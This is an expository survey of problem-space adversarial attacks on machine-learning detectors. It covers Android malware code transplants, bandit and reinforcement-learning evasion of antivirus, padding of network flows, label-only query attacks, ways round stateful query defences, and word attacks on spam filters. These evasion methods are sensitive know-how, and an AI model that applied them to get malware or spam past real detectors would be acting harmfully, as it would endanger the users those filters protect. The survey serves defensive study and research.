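# Problem-space adversarial attacks on language models, autonomous vehicles, spam filters and intrusion detectors: a comparison

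## What is a problem-space attack?

A problem-space attack deceives a machine-learning system by changing the real object that the system examines, such as an email, a stream of network traffic, a road sign, a computer program or a passage of text. A feature-space attack changes only the numbers that the system computes from that object, so an attacker who finds the right numbers must still make a real object that produces them. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of how learned systems behave when someone is trying to make them fail. The difference matters most for systems that routinely face attackers, such as spam filters, network intrusion detectors, autonomous vehicles and large language models.

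Most of the theory is about classifiers. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, by rules it has learned from labelled examples. An earlier step turns each email into a vector, a list of numbers representing features such as how many links the email contains, whether a certain word occurs, and how old the sender's domain is. The classifier works on this vector rather than on the email itself. The problem space, Z, is the set of real objects that an attacker can create or change. The feature space, X, is the set of vectors that a model computes from such objects. The feature mapping, φ, is the function that turns an object into its vector, so an object z has the features x = φ(z).

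If a filter uses just two features, each email is a point on a sheet of paper. Training amounts to drawing a line, called the decision boundary, that separates the spam from the legitimate mail as well as the examples allow. The classifier computes a score for each point, which is positive on one side of the boundary, negative on the other, and zero on the boundary itself. Real detectors work the same way, though they use hundreds or thousands of features and their boundaries can be very crooked.

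An evasion attack moves an input across the boundary after training, while the model is in use. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) gives two standard examples: malware whose code an attacker modifies until a detector classifies it as legitimate software, and images that look unchanged to a person but that a vision model misclassifies.

### From a vector back to an object

For years researchers studied the evasion of PDF scanners, Android malware detectors and intrusion detectors separately, and it was hard to compare how realistic the attacks were. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gave these attacks a common notation, which later work on both malware and network traffic has adopted.

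They begin with the attack on the numbers. The attacker has an object z with features x and wants the classifier to assign it to a target class t, for example "benign". Let fₜ be a function that is negative when the classifier assigns class t, and more negative the more confidently it does so. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes this function as small as possible:

δ∗ = argmin fₜ(x + δ), subject to δ ⊨ Ω

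The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", and Ω stands for the limits on the feature values. For instance, a byte count cannot be negative, and an average must stay consistent with the total it is computed from. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) writes these limits as a list of inequalities, each of which can involve several features. If the attacker knows the model's parameters, the search is fairly routine. The gradient of fₜ shows how to change each feature to lower the function fastest, and the attacker takes small steps in that direction until the point crosses the boundary. A low-confidence attack stops there, while a high-confidence attack continues into the benign region.

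A feature-space attack produces a vector, which an attacker can't send as an email. Finding a real object whose features match that vector is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and its difficulty depends on the feature mapping φ.

If φ is invertible, each vector corresponds to exactly one object, so the attacker can run the mapping backwards to get that object. Digital images come close to this when the features are the pixel values, except that the attacker has to round them to whole numbers from 0 to 255.

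If φ is differentiable but not invertible, an attacker can still compute how a small change to the object changes its features. In a deep neural network that takes images as input, φ computes internal features from the pixels. It is not invertible because many different images can share the same features. But the attacker can use backpropagation, the same method used to train the network, to compute the gradient through φ to the pixels and find which ones to brighten.

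Neither route works if φ is neither invertible nor differentiable, as is usual for software. A malware detector may record which permissions an app requests and which system functions it calls, each as a 0 or a 1. These values can't change gradually, so φ isn't differentiable. It isn't invertible either, because many programs share the same vector and some vectors match no program. The gradient in feature space may indicate that adding a certain function call would help, but it doesn't show how to write code that makes the call and still runs.

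An image differs from a program mainly because an attacker can alter one pixel without touching its neighbours and the picture still shows the same thing, whereas altering one byte in a program can stop it from starting.

### The constraints on a real object

For the problem-space attack Pierazzi and colleagues keep the goal and change what the attacker searches over. The attacker now chooses a sequence of transformations, T = Tₙ ∘ … ∘ T₁, each of which turns one object into another by padding a packet, say, or inserting a function. The task becomes:

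argmin fₜ(φ(T(z))), subject to T(z) ⊨ Γ

Here Γ is the set of problem-space constraints, of which there are four kinds.

The available transformations are the changes the attacker can make in practice. For example, an attacker who sends traffic to a server can pad their own packets but cannot control the size of the server's replies.

Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the attacker needs. For example, malware must still steal data, and a phishing link must still open. Pierazzi and colleagues express this as a suite of automated tests that must give the same results before and after the change. This makes the requirement checkable, but the check is only as good as the tests, and many researchers run none. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) points out that the problem-space attacks published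 by then against network intrusion detectors had not been evaluated for whether the altered traffic still did harm.

An object is plausible if a person who inspects it finds nothing odd about it. The tests for plausibility are manual, such as a survey that asks developers whether a piece of source code looks as if a human wrote it.

The remaining constraint is robustness to preprocessing. Many systems clean their inputs before classifying them, by compressing images, filtering noise out of audio or stripping dead code from programs, and an attack fails if it relies on a detail that the cleaning removes. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an attack on PDF malware detectors that turned out to exploit the presence of font objects, which are easy to fake and to strip out. In their formula, every expected cleaning operation A must leave the altered object T(z) unchanged: A(T(z)) = T(z). Taken literally,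 this is too strict, because compression changes almost any image a little and the attacker only needs the misclassification to survive. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, replaced the name with "absent artifacts", which emphasizes the traces that an attack leaves behind.

The limits on real objects (Γ) determine the limits on their numerical features (Ω). Some real limits, such as the need to look plausible to a suspicious analyst, may have no numerical form.

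### Side-effect features

Meeting these constraints usually changes the feature vector in ways the attacker did not intend. Suppose a malware author wants to add one feature, a call to a certain system function, because benign apps tend to have it. The call needs valid parameters, the parameters need code that creates them, and that code needs imported libraries. Each addition may switch on a feature the author did not want, called a side-effect feature. Pierazzi and colleagues collect these in a vector η, so the object the attacker builds has the features x + δ∗ + η instead of the intended x + δ∗.

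Side effects follow no gradient and can push the score either way. In software, the attacker generally cannot compute them in advance, because the same code fragment can have different side effects in different host programs. But if the attacker had already found the most confident feature-space attack that Ω allows, η can only weaken it or leave it unchanged. The paper compares this step to projection in numerical optimisation. The ideal point lies outside the region that real objects occupy, and the attacker loses some confidence by moving it back inside.

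Pierazzi and colleagues describe eleven attacks in these terms, their own included. Five of them show the range.

| Object | What the attacker changes | What keeps its meaning or function | Preprocessing | Side-effect features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital image | Pixel values | A cap on the size of the change | Not considered | None |
| Recorded speech | Added noise | A cap on loudness | Survives MP3 compression, but not playback through the air | None |
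| Text | Characters and words | Look-alike characters, words of similar meaning | Not considered | None |
| Malicious PDF | Elements of the file's internal tree | A sandbox test that the malicious network activity still occurs | Fails if the cleaning removes spurious features such as font objects | Close to none |
| Android malware | Added code from benign apps | Added code that never runs | Survives removal of redundant code | Present |

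The first rows, where the attacker's task looks easy, describe attacks on files. Pierazzi and colleagues also list an attack on face recognition in which the attacker prints a pattern on spectacle frames. That attack is not robust to particular lighting or camera distances. The mapping is still differentiable, but the gradient does not account for how the pattern changes between the printer and the camera lens.

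### A padded network flow

An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. A flow is the traffic of one connection between two computers. This one has 10 packets and 1,000 bytes, hence a mean packet size of 100 bytes. An intrusion detector computes

score = 4 − 0.04 · (mean packet size) + 0.002 · (total bytes)

and sounds the alarm if the score is above 0. For this flow the score is 4 − 4 + 2 = 2, so the alarm sounds.

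In feature space, the attacker can easily lower the score by raising the mean, which has a negative weight, and leaving the total unchanged. Raising the mean by 50 bytes brings the score to 0, and raising it further makes the score negative.

But no flow of ten packets can have those features, because a mean of 151 bytes and a total of 1,000 imply 6.62 packets. This problem is familiar in experiments. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) tests detectors by moving the features of attack flows towards the average benign flow, and warns that doing this naively can yield negative byte counts and fractional packet counts. The paper therefore forces each vector back into a plausible range, but does not claim that a real attacker could produce the resulting traffic.

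Now let the attacker do something real and pad every packet with p bytes. The mean becomes 100 + p and the total becomes 1,000 + 10p:

score = 4 − 0.04 · (100 + p) + 0.002 · (1,000 + 10p) = 2 − 0.02p

The padding is now half as effective, so the attacker needs just over 100 bytes per packet, twice the feature-space estimate, and the flow roughly doubles in size. Total bytes is the side-effect feature here. The attacker did not want to change it, but making the ten packets longer necessarily increases their total size.

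It can be worse than a doubling, because in a flow of n packets, each byte of padding per packet changes the score by −0.04 + 0.002n, which is zero when n is 20. Beyond 20 packets, padding raises the score, although raising the mean alone would still lower it in the formula. An attacker who can repack the original 1,000 bytes into six packets raises the mean to about 167, leaves the total unchanged (ignoring packet headers) and gets a score of about −0.67 without any padding. These outcomes depend on which transformations are available, since the detector is the same throughout. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) accordingly separates the features that a sender can change directly from those the sender can only influence indirectly and those the sender cannot affect.

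### When does an attack exist?

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about this, a necessary condition and a sufficient one.

The necessary condition is that a feature-space attack exists. In symbols, a valid T with fₜ(φ(T(z))) < 0 exists only if

∃ δ ⊨ Ω such that fₜ(x + δ) < 0

To prove this, suppose that some sequence of transformations works. Each step shifts the features, and the shifts add up to a total change. This total satisfies Ω because the real constraints in Γ are at least as strict as the numerical ones, so it is itself a successful feature-space attack.

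This is useful to a defender because if no permitted change to the numbers gets past the classifier, no real object will either. But the conclusion holds only if Ω includes every change that attackers can actually make. It also requires a proof that no permitted change succeeds, because a search can miss one that does.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a vector can fall on the benign side of the boundary without any real object having that vector. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on industrial intrusion detection, the formalism explains why success rates in feature space systematically overestimate the ones that attackers can achieve. Every successful real attack has a corresponding successful vector, but the feature-space rates also count some vectors that no real object has.

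The sufficient condition adds a strong requirement to the existence of a feature-space attack:

∀ δ ⊨ Ω, ∃ T such that T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ

If an attacker knows transformations that can change any feature by any permitted amount without changing the others, the attacker can build a real object for any attack the numerical search finds. Digital images roughly meet this condition. If the condition holds for only some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those and still be sure that any attack it finds can be built.

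An attack can succeed even when this condition fails. The padded flow fails it, since padding can't move the mean by itself, but the flow still evades the detector. The condition requires a workable sequence of transformations for every conceivable δ, while an attacker needs only one such sequence. Most practical cases lie between the two conditions, where the theorems don't establish whether an attack is possible or estimate how long a search would take.

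Rullo (2026) argues in *Phantomware* that an attacker may be unable to evade a malware detector. The working variants of a piece of malware form a discrete and heavily constrained set, and a detector might recognise every one of them. Even where an evading variant exists, no fixed number of attempts guarantees that an attack will find it. This is correct, but it describes the worst case over all malware, detectors and attacks. An attack could still succeed nearly every time against the detectors people use.

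Attackers can't apply the gradient directly to objects like programs, so they search in other ways. Pierazzi and colleagues call a search problem-driven if it starts with random mutations of the object and learns which ones help. A gradient-driven search uses an approximate inverse of φ, which maps a desired change in the features to changes in the object that tend to produce it. Some attacks combine the two.

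### Android malware that passes as benign

The paper tests its formalism by using it to build an attack on DREBIN, an Android malware detector that records whether items such as permissions, web addresses and app components are present, gives each a weight and adds up the weights. It also reports attacks on Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change many more features to shift the total. In both cases the attacker is assumed to have white-box access, the most generous assumption possible, which means perfect knowledge of the training data, feature set, learning algorithm and parameters.

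The attack makes malware look benign by only adding code. A program-analysis tool extracts working slices of code from benign apps, along with whatever each slice needs to be valid, and inserts them into the malware. The added code sits behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs and the malicious behaviour doesn't change. It is very hard to tell that the condition is always false without running the program.

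The attack accounted for side effects from the start. For each of the 500 features that counted most strongly towards "benign", the researchers collected five candidate slices and inserted each into a nearly empty app to see which other features it added. They discarded any slice whose side effects outweighed its benefit. For each piece of malware, the algorithm then ranked the slices by how far they would lower the score, given what the app already contained, and added them until the app was classified as benign. To avoid suspicion, it rejected slices that would add more than one new permission, or any permission that Android's documentation lists as dangerous.

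The dataset held 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, with two thirds for training and the rest for testing. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, plain DREBIN caught 5,330 and the hardened version caught 4,108. The researchers attacked only the apps that were caught. Their low-confidence attack stops just after the malware crosses the decision boundary, while their high-confidence attack continues until the malware scores like an ordinary benign app.

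Every app that was transplanted without a software error evaded its detector, a 100% success rate in all four combinations of detector and confidence. The tool completed 89.5% of transplants for the low-confidence attack on plain DREBIN, but only 73.3% for the high-confidence attack on the hardened version. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in the research prototype and exclude them from the success rate. This is fair for judging whether the attack is possible, but less so for estimating how often an attacker using the prototype would have succeeded. Injecting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes.

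The hardened detector, Sec-SVM, forced the attacker to change more features. But the resulting apps differed little, in size and similar statistics, from those that evaded plain DREBIN, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps. Sec-SVM's design used the number of changed features as the measure of an attacker's effort. On this evidence, that measure overstated the protection, because a single transplant can switch on many features at once.

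The experiment left several things untested. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which they describe as a smoke test, but they relied on the way they had built the apps to preserve the malicious behaviour. Both detectors inspect programs without running them. A detector that watched an app run would never see the transplanted code, because that code does not execute. The researchers also deliberately split the training and test data at random to exclude detectors' gradual loss of accuracy as software changes, so that any success would be due to the attack.

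The 2020 attack assumed perfect knowledge of the target, which most real attackers could not have. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), who include two of the 2020 authors, ran the same greedy method against Android detectors that returned only a verdict, so the attacker had to use a stand-in model as a guide. The greedy method evaded detection for 77.7% of malware when the stand-in matched the target's design and for 65.2% across all pairings of stand-in and target. A strategy that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning reached 96.6% and 78.8%, respectively.

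## What does an attacker gain by interacting with the target?

In McFadden and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could use each verdict to decide what to change next. An attack is interactive if it uses earlier responses to choose its next input, and each input it sends is a query. Without this feedback, an attacker has to prepare every input in advance.

Writers on security often group language models, autonomous vehicles, spam filters and intrusion detectors together because an outsider can submit inputs to all of them and may see what follows, but how much the outsider sees varies a lot. A spammer can open an account with a mail provider and check which test messages reach the inbox, and the user of a language model can read the reply and rewrite the prompt. Someone who tampers with a road sign may get to watch a few passing cars. An intrusion detector typically shows its alarm to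 the defender, so the attacker may have to guess whether it went off by checking if the connection survives.

Security researchers call probing a deployed model an exploratory attack, as opposed to a causative attack, which corrupts the training data. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, studied exploratory attacks in which the attacker learns only whether the system accepted or rejected each input. In their example, a spammer sends two emails that differ in one word. If the filter blocks only the email containing that word, the spammer knows which word to disguise. Encryption and access controls do little against such probes because they arrive through the same channel as ordinary use.

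Sethi and Kantardzic attacked classifiers on ten datasets, as well as Google's cloud prediction service, knowing only the number, type and range of the features. This is a modest assumption for spam, where the features may be little more than English words. But their attacker and defender work in the same feature space, so the attacker doesn't have to build a real object.

### What comes back from a query

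*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts them along four dimensions by what each assumes about the attacker.

| What varies | Worst for the attacker | In between | Best for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | None | | Allowed, perhaps in limited numbers |
| Feedback from each query | The predicted label only | Scores for the few likeliest classes | Scores for every class |
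| Likeness of the attacker's own data to the target's training data | No overlap | Partial overlap | Same distribution |
| Amount of that data | Too little to train a useful model | | Enough to train one |

They also note whether the attacker has a pretrained model, because someone who downloads one benefits from its training data without having the data.

Many combinations had no attacks. Only one attack had been designed for the middle level of feedback, although commercial image services commonly provide this level by returning scores for a few likely classes. Hardly anyone had studied attackers who have plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, though Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic case.

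Researchers adapted a strong score-based attack to a target that reveals only its top score. With up to 100,000 queries per image, the adapted attack clearly beat an earlier one but mostly lost to an attack that used the label and ignored the score. An attacker who has scores can always ignore them, so having them should never make an attack less successful. The label-only attack probably won because researchers had put far more work into that setting, which would mean that published success rates partly reflect how much work each setting has received.

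### Searching by score and by label

If the target returns a score f(x), an attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing any parameters. The simplest method changes one feature at a time by a small amount h and measures how much the score moves:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

Here eᵢ is the vector that has a 1 for feature i and 0 everywhere else. For a model with 1,000 features, finding the direction for a single step takes 1,001 queries, one for the starting point and one for each feature. Later methods change many features at once in a random direction. Each such query gives the slope along that direction, and averaging over several directions gives a rougher gradient with fewer queries.

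A bare label carries much less information. A tiny change to one feature almost never flips the verdict, so the attacker learns nothing from most small steps. Label-only attacks on images therefore begin on the far side of the boundary. The attacker takes a picture that already belongs to the target class t and moves it towards the original picture x, keeping the desired verdict throughout:

min d(x′, x), subject to C(x′) = t

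C(x′) is the label that the classifier returns, and d measures the distance between two pictures. The attacker first bisects the line between the two pictures by testing the midpoint, keeping the half in which the label changes, and repeating. Ten answers locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the line's length. The attacker then tries small random changes around the boundary point, sees which keep the wanted label, moves in the direction they suggest, and bisects again. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, observe that, given enough queries, label-only attacks can match attacks with full knowledge of the model.

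Bisection also works on the padded network flow, if the attacker can tell whether the alarm went off. The ten-packet flow triggers the alarm without padding and passes with 1,024 extra bytes per packet. Ten more tests, starting at 512 bytes, find the threshold, which is about 100 bytes, to the nearest byte. But padding raises the score of a flow of more than 20 packets, so the attacker could test every amount of padding without reaching the boundary.

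Estimating a full gradient is much harder outside images. The 1,001 queries require 1,000 real objects that each differ from the original in exactly one feature, and side-effect features usually make that impossible. An attacker also cannot move gradually from a benign program to a malicious one, because there is generally no working program halfway between them. Problem-space attackers search over whole transformations instead.

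An attacker who can see the target's scores can use evolutionary search, which means making a population of altered objects, keeping those with the best scores, combining and mutating them, and testing the next generation. *MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes one such attack on Windows malware detectors, which pastes in content from benign programs and ranks variants by the detector's confidence plus the amount of added content. Another, on PDF malware, inserts, deletes and replaces objects inside the file and saves the sequences that worked for use on later files. Both rely on a graded score, because labels alone don't show which of the detected variants came closest to evading the detector.

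### Malware and the multi-armed bandit

Song and colleagues built an attack for detectors that return only a verdict, as commercial antivirus products usually do. They treat the choice of changes as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Each machine represents one kind of change together with its content, such as adding a section to the file and filling it with a particular piece of benign data. The attacker must divide a limited number of attempts between changes that have worked before and changes that might work better.

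The attack keeps two counts for each machine, α for successes and β for failures, both starting at 1. Before each play, it draws a random number from every machine's Beta(α, β) distribution and picks the machine with the highest number. The distribution describes how likely each possible payout rate is, given the machine's record so far. A machine with eight successes and two failures has α = 9 and β = 3, and its draws average 0.75. An untried machine's draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if these were the only two machines, the attack would still pick the untried one a quarter of the time. As evidence accumulates, the draws settle near each machine's true rate, and the attack picks the weak machines less and less often.

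This method, Thompson sampling, also copes with slow feedback. The antivirus products took seconds or even minutes to scan a file. A rule that always picks the current leader would keep picking the same machine until a result came back, whereas random draws keep spreading the attempts across machines.

After a success, the attack removes the changes one by one, tests whether the file still evades detection, and tries to replace each remaining change with a smaller one. Only the changes left after this pruning get credit, and there are usually just one or two. Successful content becomes a new machine that the attack can use on later files. The pruning requires extra queries, but Song and colleagues argue that without it the learner would reward changes that did nothing.

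The attack successfully modified 97.7% of 5,000 Windows malware files to evade MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and 74.4% to evade EMBER, which applies decision trees to 2,350 extracted features. The evolutionary attack, which used only the target's labels, succeeded on 63.6% against MalConv and 50.0% against EMBER. An earlier attack based on Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, did no better than random changes. Song and colleagues think its search space was too large to explore in 60 trials.

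In a sandbox test, 217 of the 225 files that Song and colleagues altered with single changes behaved as before. Only 93 of the 253 files altered with the Q-learning attack's tools did. An evaluation based only on the detector's verdicts would have counted many broken files as successes for the Q-learning attack.

Three commercial antivirus products were harder to evade, with attack success rates between 32% and 48%. The bandit's lead over random choice also shrank, to 8 or 9 percentage points on two products and almost nothing on the third. Judging by which changes worked, Song and colleagues suspect that the third relies mainly on signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known malware. Changing a single byte let 33 files evade that product.

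These figures cover only the scan that happens before a program runs. The researchers also altered 30 ransomware files and ran them. Two of the products blocked all 30. The third let all 30 encrypt the machine's files while it was offline, but detected every one when it could consult its maker's cloud service. Whether deceiving one component defeated the whole product therefore depended on a design choice unrelated to the classifier.

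### Learning when to query

Unlike the bandit, which treats each change separately, reinforcement learning can take account of what the attacker has already done. A learner observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward over time. In REPLICANT, the Android attack by McFadden and colleagues, the state is the current app's feature vector. The action is either to submit the app to the detector or to insert another fragment of benign code, chosen by a second part of the policy.

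The reward is 100 points for evading the detector, minus one point for each inserted fragment and one for each submission that the detector catches. An attack that inserts five fragments and gets caught once before succeeding earns 100 − 5 − 1 = 94 points, while one that needs twelve fragments and four failed submissions earns 84. The reward therefore favors attacks that insert few fragments and make few submissions. Early in training, almost every submission fails, so the learner could learn never to submit anything. To prevent this, the training procedure forces a submission every ten steps and gives no reward or penalty for it.

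All this training happens on a surrogate, a detector the attacker owns. The attacker then uses the trained policy against the real target, with at most 20 queries per app. McFadden and colleagues tested this approach on seven detector designs and three feature sets, in 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target. They gave most of the rival strategies the same code fragments. The table compares the average over all pairings with the cases in which surrogate and target share a design.

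| Strategy | Success, same design | Average queries | Success, all pairings | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 3.6 | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| MAB-Malware's bandit, adapted to Android | 85.6% | 6.0 | 71.2% | 9.0 |
| Greedy choice guided by the surrogate | 77.7% | 6.5 | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Random changes, kept if the surrogate's score falls | 69.7% | 9.9 | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random changes, random submissions | 62.6% | 10.0 | 59.4% | 10.4 |
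| REPLICANT's apps built on the surrogate, sent once | 59.4% | 1 | 43.3% | 1 |

The first and last rows come closest to isolating the value of interaction, because they use the same policy, surrogates and code fragments and differ in whether the attacker may react to the target. Interaction raised success from 43.3% to 78.8%, and the interactive attack overtook the one without feedback from the target within about three queries on average. Interaction helped even more when the surrogate and target had little in common. When the surrogate differed from the hardest detector in design, feature set and training period, apps evaded detection 4.2% of the time without interaction and 41.1% with it.

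Random choice did surprisingly well, which suggests that much of the success comes from having good code fragments and being allowed to retry. Over all pairings, it even beat the attack that follows the surrogate's score, so a misleading score can evidently be worse than no score.

The absolute rates need more caution. McFadden and colleagues attacked only malware that every detector had caught, and those detectors missed an average of 63.8% of the following year's malware even without an attack. They also ran the attacks on feature vectors, using the recorded effect of each code fragment, rather than rebuilding and testing every app. An attacker who had to build working apps would probably do somewhat worse, because Pierazzi and colleagues found that side effects varied and some transplants failed.

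### What limits the number of queries

Suya and colleagues note that rate limits, the price of using a commercial interface, and the wish not to arouse suspicion all restrict how often an attacker can query a target. Sethi and Kantardzic likewise assume that the attacker can probe only until the defender notices or the money runs out. By these standards, 20 queries per app is realistic for most online services, but the 100,000 queries per image allowed in the image experiment is too many.

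An attacker who has a copy of the product avoids some limits. Song and colleagues installed the antivirus programs on their own virtual machines, where they could not be rate-limited or banned. A mail provider has more control because its filter runs on its own servers. Suya and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which the attacker holds the hardware but the model is encrypted in a protected part of the processor. The attacker can't read the model's parameters but can query it without limit.

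Queries can also reveal the attack to defenders. An attacker could test malware on VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus engines, but antivirus companies use submitted files to retrain their models. Song and colleagues kept their altered samples off VirusTotal to avoid distorting those models. A criminal would also have reason to avoid it, because each test might help antivirus companies detect the attack.

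Defenders can use this by attacking their own detector and retraining it on the results. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, did so repeatedly with MAB-Malware on three malware families. After each round, they added the successful evasions to the training data and attacked the new detector. The evasion rate was as high as 90% against ordinary detectors and those retrained only once, but fell to between 0 and 1.89% with repeated retraining. The average number of queries per success rose up to a hundredfold, which may matter more to an attacker with a limited budget.

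However, the detector was tested against the same tool that had produced its training examples. McFadden and colleagues also tested detectors against attacks that differed from those used in training. They retrained detectors over 15 rounds against a version of REPLICANT with access to the detector's confidence scores. This cut that attack's success rate to 9.9% and that of the greedy attack, which wasn't used in training, to 16.3%. But when they trained the detectors with only half of the code fragments and let the attacker use all of them, REPLICANT succeeded 91.3% of the time. So retraining works fairly well against a new strategy but poorly against new code fragments. It also hurt ordinary detection at first, lowering the detectors' average F1 score, which penalises both missed malware and false alarms, from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month.

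### Defences that remember earlier queries

A classifier normally evaluates each input independently, but an attacker who bisects a line or adds one fragment after another sends a series of similar inputs. A stateful defence stores past queries, looks for such a series, and refuses to answer or takes other action when it finds one.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trace the idea to a 2020 defence by Chen and colleagues, which keeps a list of recent queries for each user. PRADA, designed to catch people copying a model through its responses, detects evasion attempts in a similar way. Both assume that the defender can tell which queries come from the same person, but an attacker can prevent this by using many accounts or a few collaborators. Blacklight, published in 2022, compares each query with earlier ones from all users, so it doesn't need to know who sent them. It rounds off each input,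 computes short fingerprints (hashes) from the result, and checks how many match those of earlier queries, since near-copies share many fingerprints. The comparison takes little enough computation to run on a busy service.

Attackers then looked for useful queries that did not resemble each other. One approach is to rotate or shift the picture a little before each query, which changes the fingerprint but usually not the label. OARS, an attack from 2023, uses Blacklight's refusals as a second source of feedback. The attacker learns from a refusal that the latest query was too similar to an earlier one, and spaces later queries further apart until the refusals stop.

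A defender can avoid this by giving misleading answers to suspicious queries instead of openly refusing them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built such a defence and trained both it and its attackers by reinforcement learning, so that each side adapted to the other. They report that their attacks bypass Blacklight even without the signal that OARS needs, and that their defence fully withstands OARS. They still conclude that an adaptive attacker will eventually defeat a fixed defence of this kind, so the defence must keep adapting too. Honest users whose queries happen to look alike will also receive some misleading answers.

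The argument for storing past queries is that hardening the model alone has not stopped label-only attacks, and a stateful defence at least forces attackers to work to disguise their queries. Sethi and Kantardzic offer evidence against the simplest such defence, which blacklists inputs similar to known attacks. An attacker who has learned roughly where the decision boundary lies can generate varied inputs that have little in common with those on the list.

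Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran their experiments on image classification, where rotating an input is easy and harmless. A malware author has fewer ways to disguise repeated queries, because each variant must still work and will share most of its code with the last. But REPLICANT averaged only 3.6 queries per app when its surrogate matched the target's design, so a stateful defence would have very few earlier queries to compare. None of the seven Android detectors in the REPLICANT study kept a record of queries, so the results don't show whether such a defence would have detected even a short series.

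## How are spam and phishing filters evaded?

Spammers can alter an email much more freely than malware authors can alter a program, because a program still has to run, while an email only has to reach an inbox and persuade whoever opens it. The sender can reword, pad or rearrange the email as long as it keeps the offer or the fake login link. However, the sender usually does not know how the filter will judge the result.

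### What the filter examines

A mail filter checks the words of the subject line and body, the headers that record where a message came from, the links, and the reputation of the sending address and server. Some filters use rules that add points for each suspicious sign, and block any message whose total exceeds a threshold. According to *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), some of these rules stay fixed while others need frequent updates because spammers keep changing their methods.

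| Input | What the sender controls | What the sender does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Everything in the subject and body | The weight the filter gives each word |
| Headers | The displayed name, the reply address and other lines written before sending | Lines that the receiving servers add, such as the address that connected to them |
| Links | The visible text and the destination | Whether the destination is already on a blocklist |
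| Reputation | The choice of domain and mail server | The past record of that server, and what recipients report |

A sender with a bad reputation can register a new domain, but that domain will not have a good reputation either. Network attackers are limited in a similar way. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D’hooge and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can issue different commands on the machines they control but cannot edit what the defender's router records.

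### Adding harmless words

Words are the cheapest of these inputs to change, and the classic attacks work on them alone. Their usual target is the naive Bayes filter, which Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), called the most popular kind of spam filter. Training consists of counting how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The filter then treats the words of a new message as independent pieces of evidence, which is the naive part, and adds up their log-odds:

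score = ln [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ ln [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legit)]

Words that are more common in spam raise the score, and words that are more common in legitimate mail lower it.

Suppose a filter delivers only messages scoring below 0, and an invented message scores +6, which means the odds that it is spam are about 400 to 1. The spammer knows some harmless words worth −0.5 each, meaning each is about 1.65 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Adding twelve of these words lowers the score to 0, which is still too high. A thirteenth lowers it to −0.5, and the filter delivers the message with its original sales pitch intact.

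The spammer can also disguise words that raise the spam score. Misspelling a word worth +2 does as much as adding four harmless words, at least until the filter learns the misspelling. Lowd and Meek describe spammers using both methods. Spammers broke up "Viagra" with punctuation after filters learned the word, and added words that mark legitimate mail after filters learned which ones do.

### Filtering as a game

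Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between two players, each with costs and rewards. The filter's operator gains from correct verdicts and loses from mistakes, and losing a legitimate email is much worse than delivering a piece of spam. In their experiments a correct verdict is worth 1, a missed spam costs 1, and a blocked legitimate message costs 10, 100 or 1,000. Blocking a message then makes sense only if its log-odds exceed

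ln [(1 + cost of blocking a legitimate message) / 2]

which comes to about 1.7, 3.9 or 6.2. The invented message at +6 now needs nine harmless words at the lowest cost and five at the middle one. At the highest cost it gets through unaltered. An operator who takes great care not to lose legitimate mail therefore makes the spammer's work easier.

The spammer pays for every change and earns a fixed reward for each spam delivered, so the best plan is the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap between the score and the threshold:

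min Σ (cost of each change), subject to Σ (fall in log-odds from each change) ≥ gap

If the cheapest set costs more than the reward, the spammer sends the original. Finding the cheapest set is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable combination of items within a weight limit. Rounding the log-odds to whole steps lets the spammer compute a good approximation quickly. When every added word costs the same, the spammer can add the most legitimate-looking words first.

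Dalvi and colleagues assumed a spammer who knew everything about the filter and could add or replace up to 20 words. They then built a filter that is given the spammer's penalty for each change. For each incoming message, it computes which ordinary spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages in one collection got past each filter when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10.

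| What the spammer changes | Got past the ordinary filter | Got past the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
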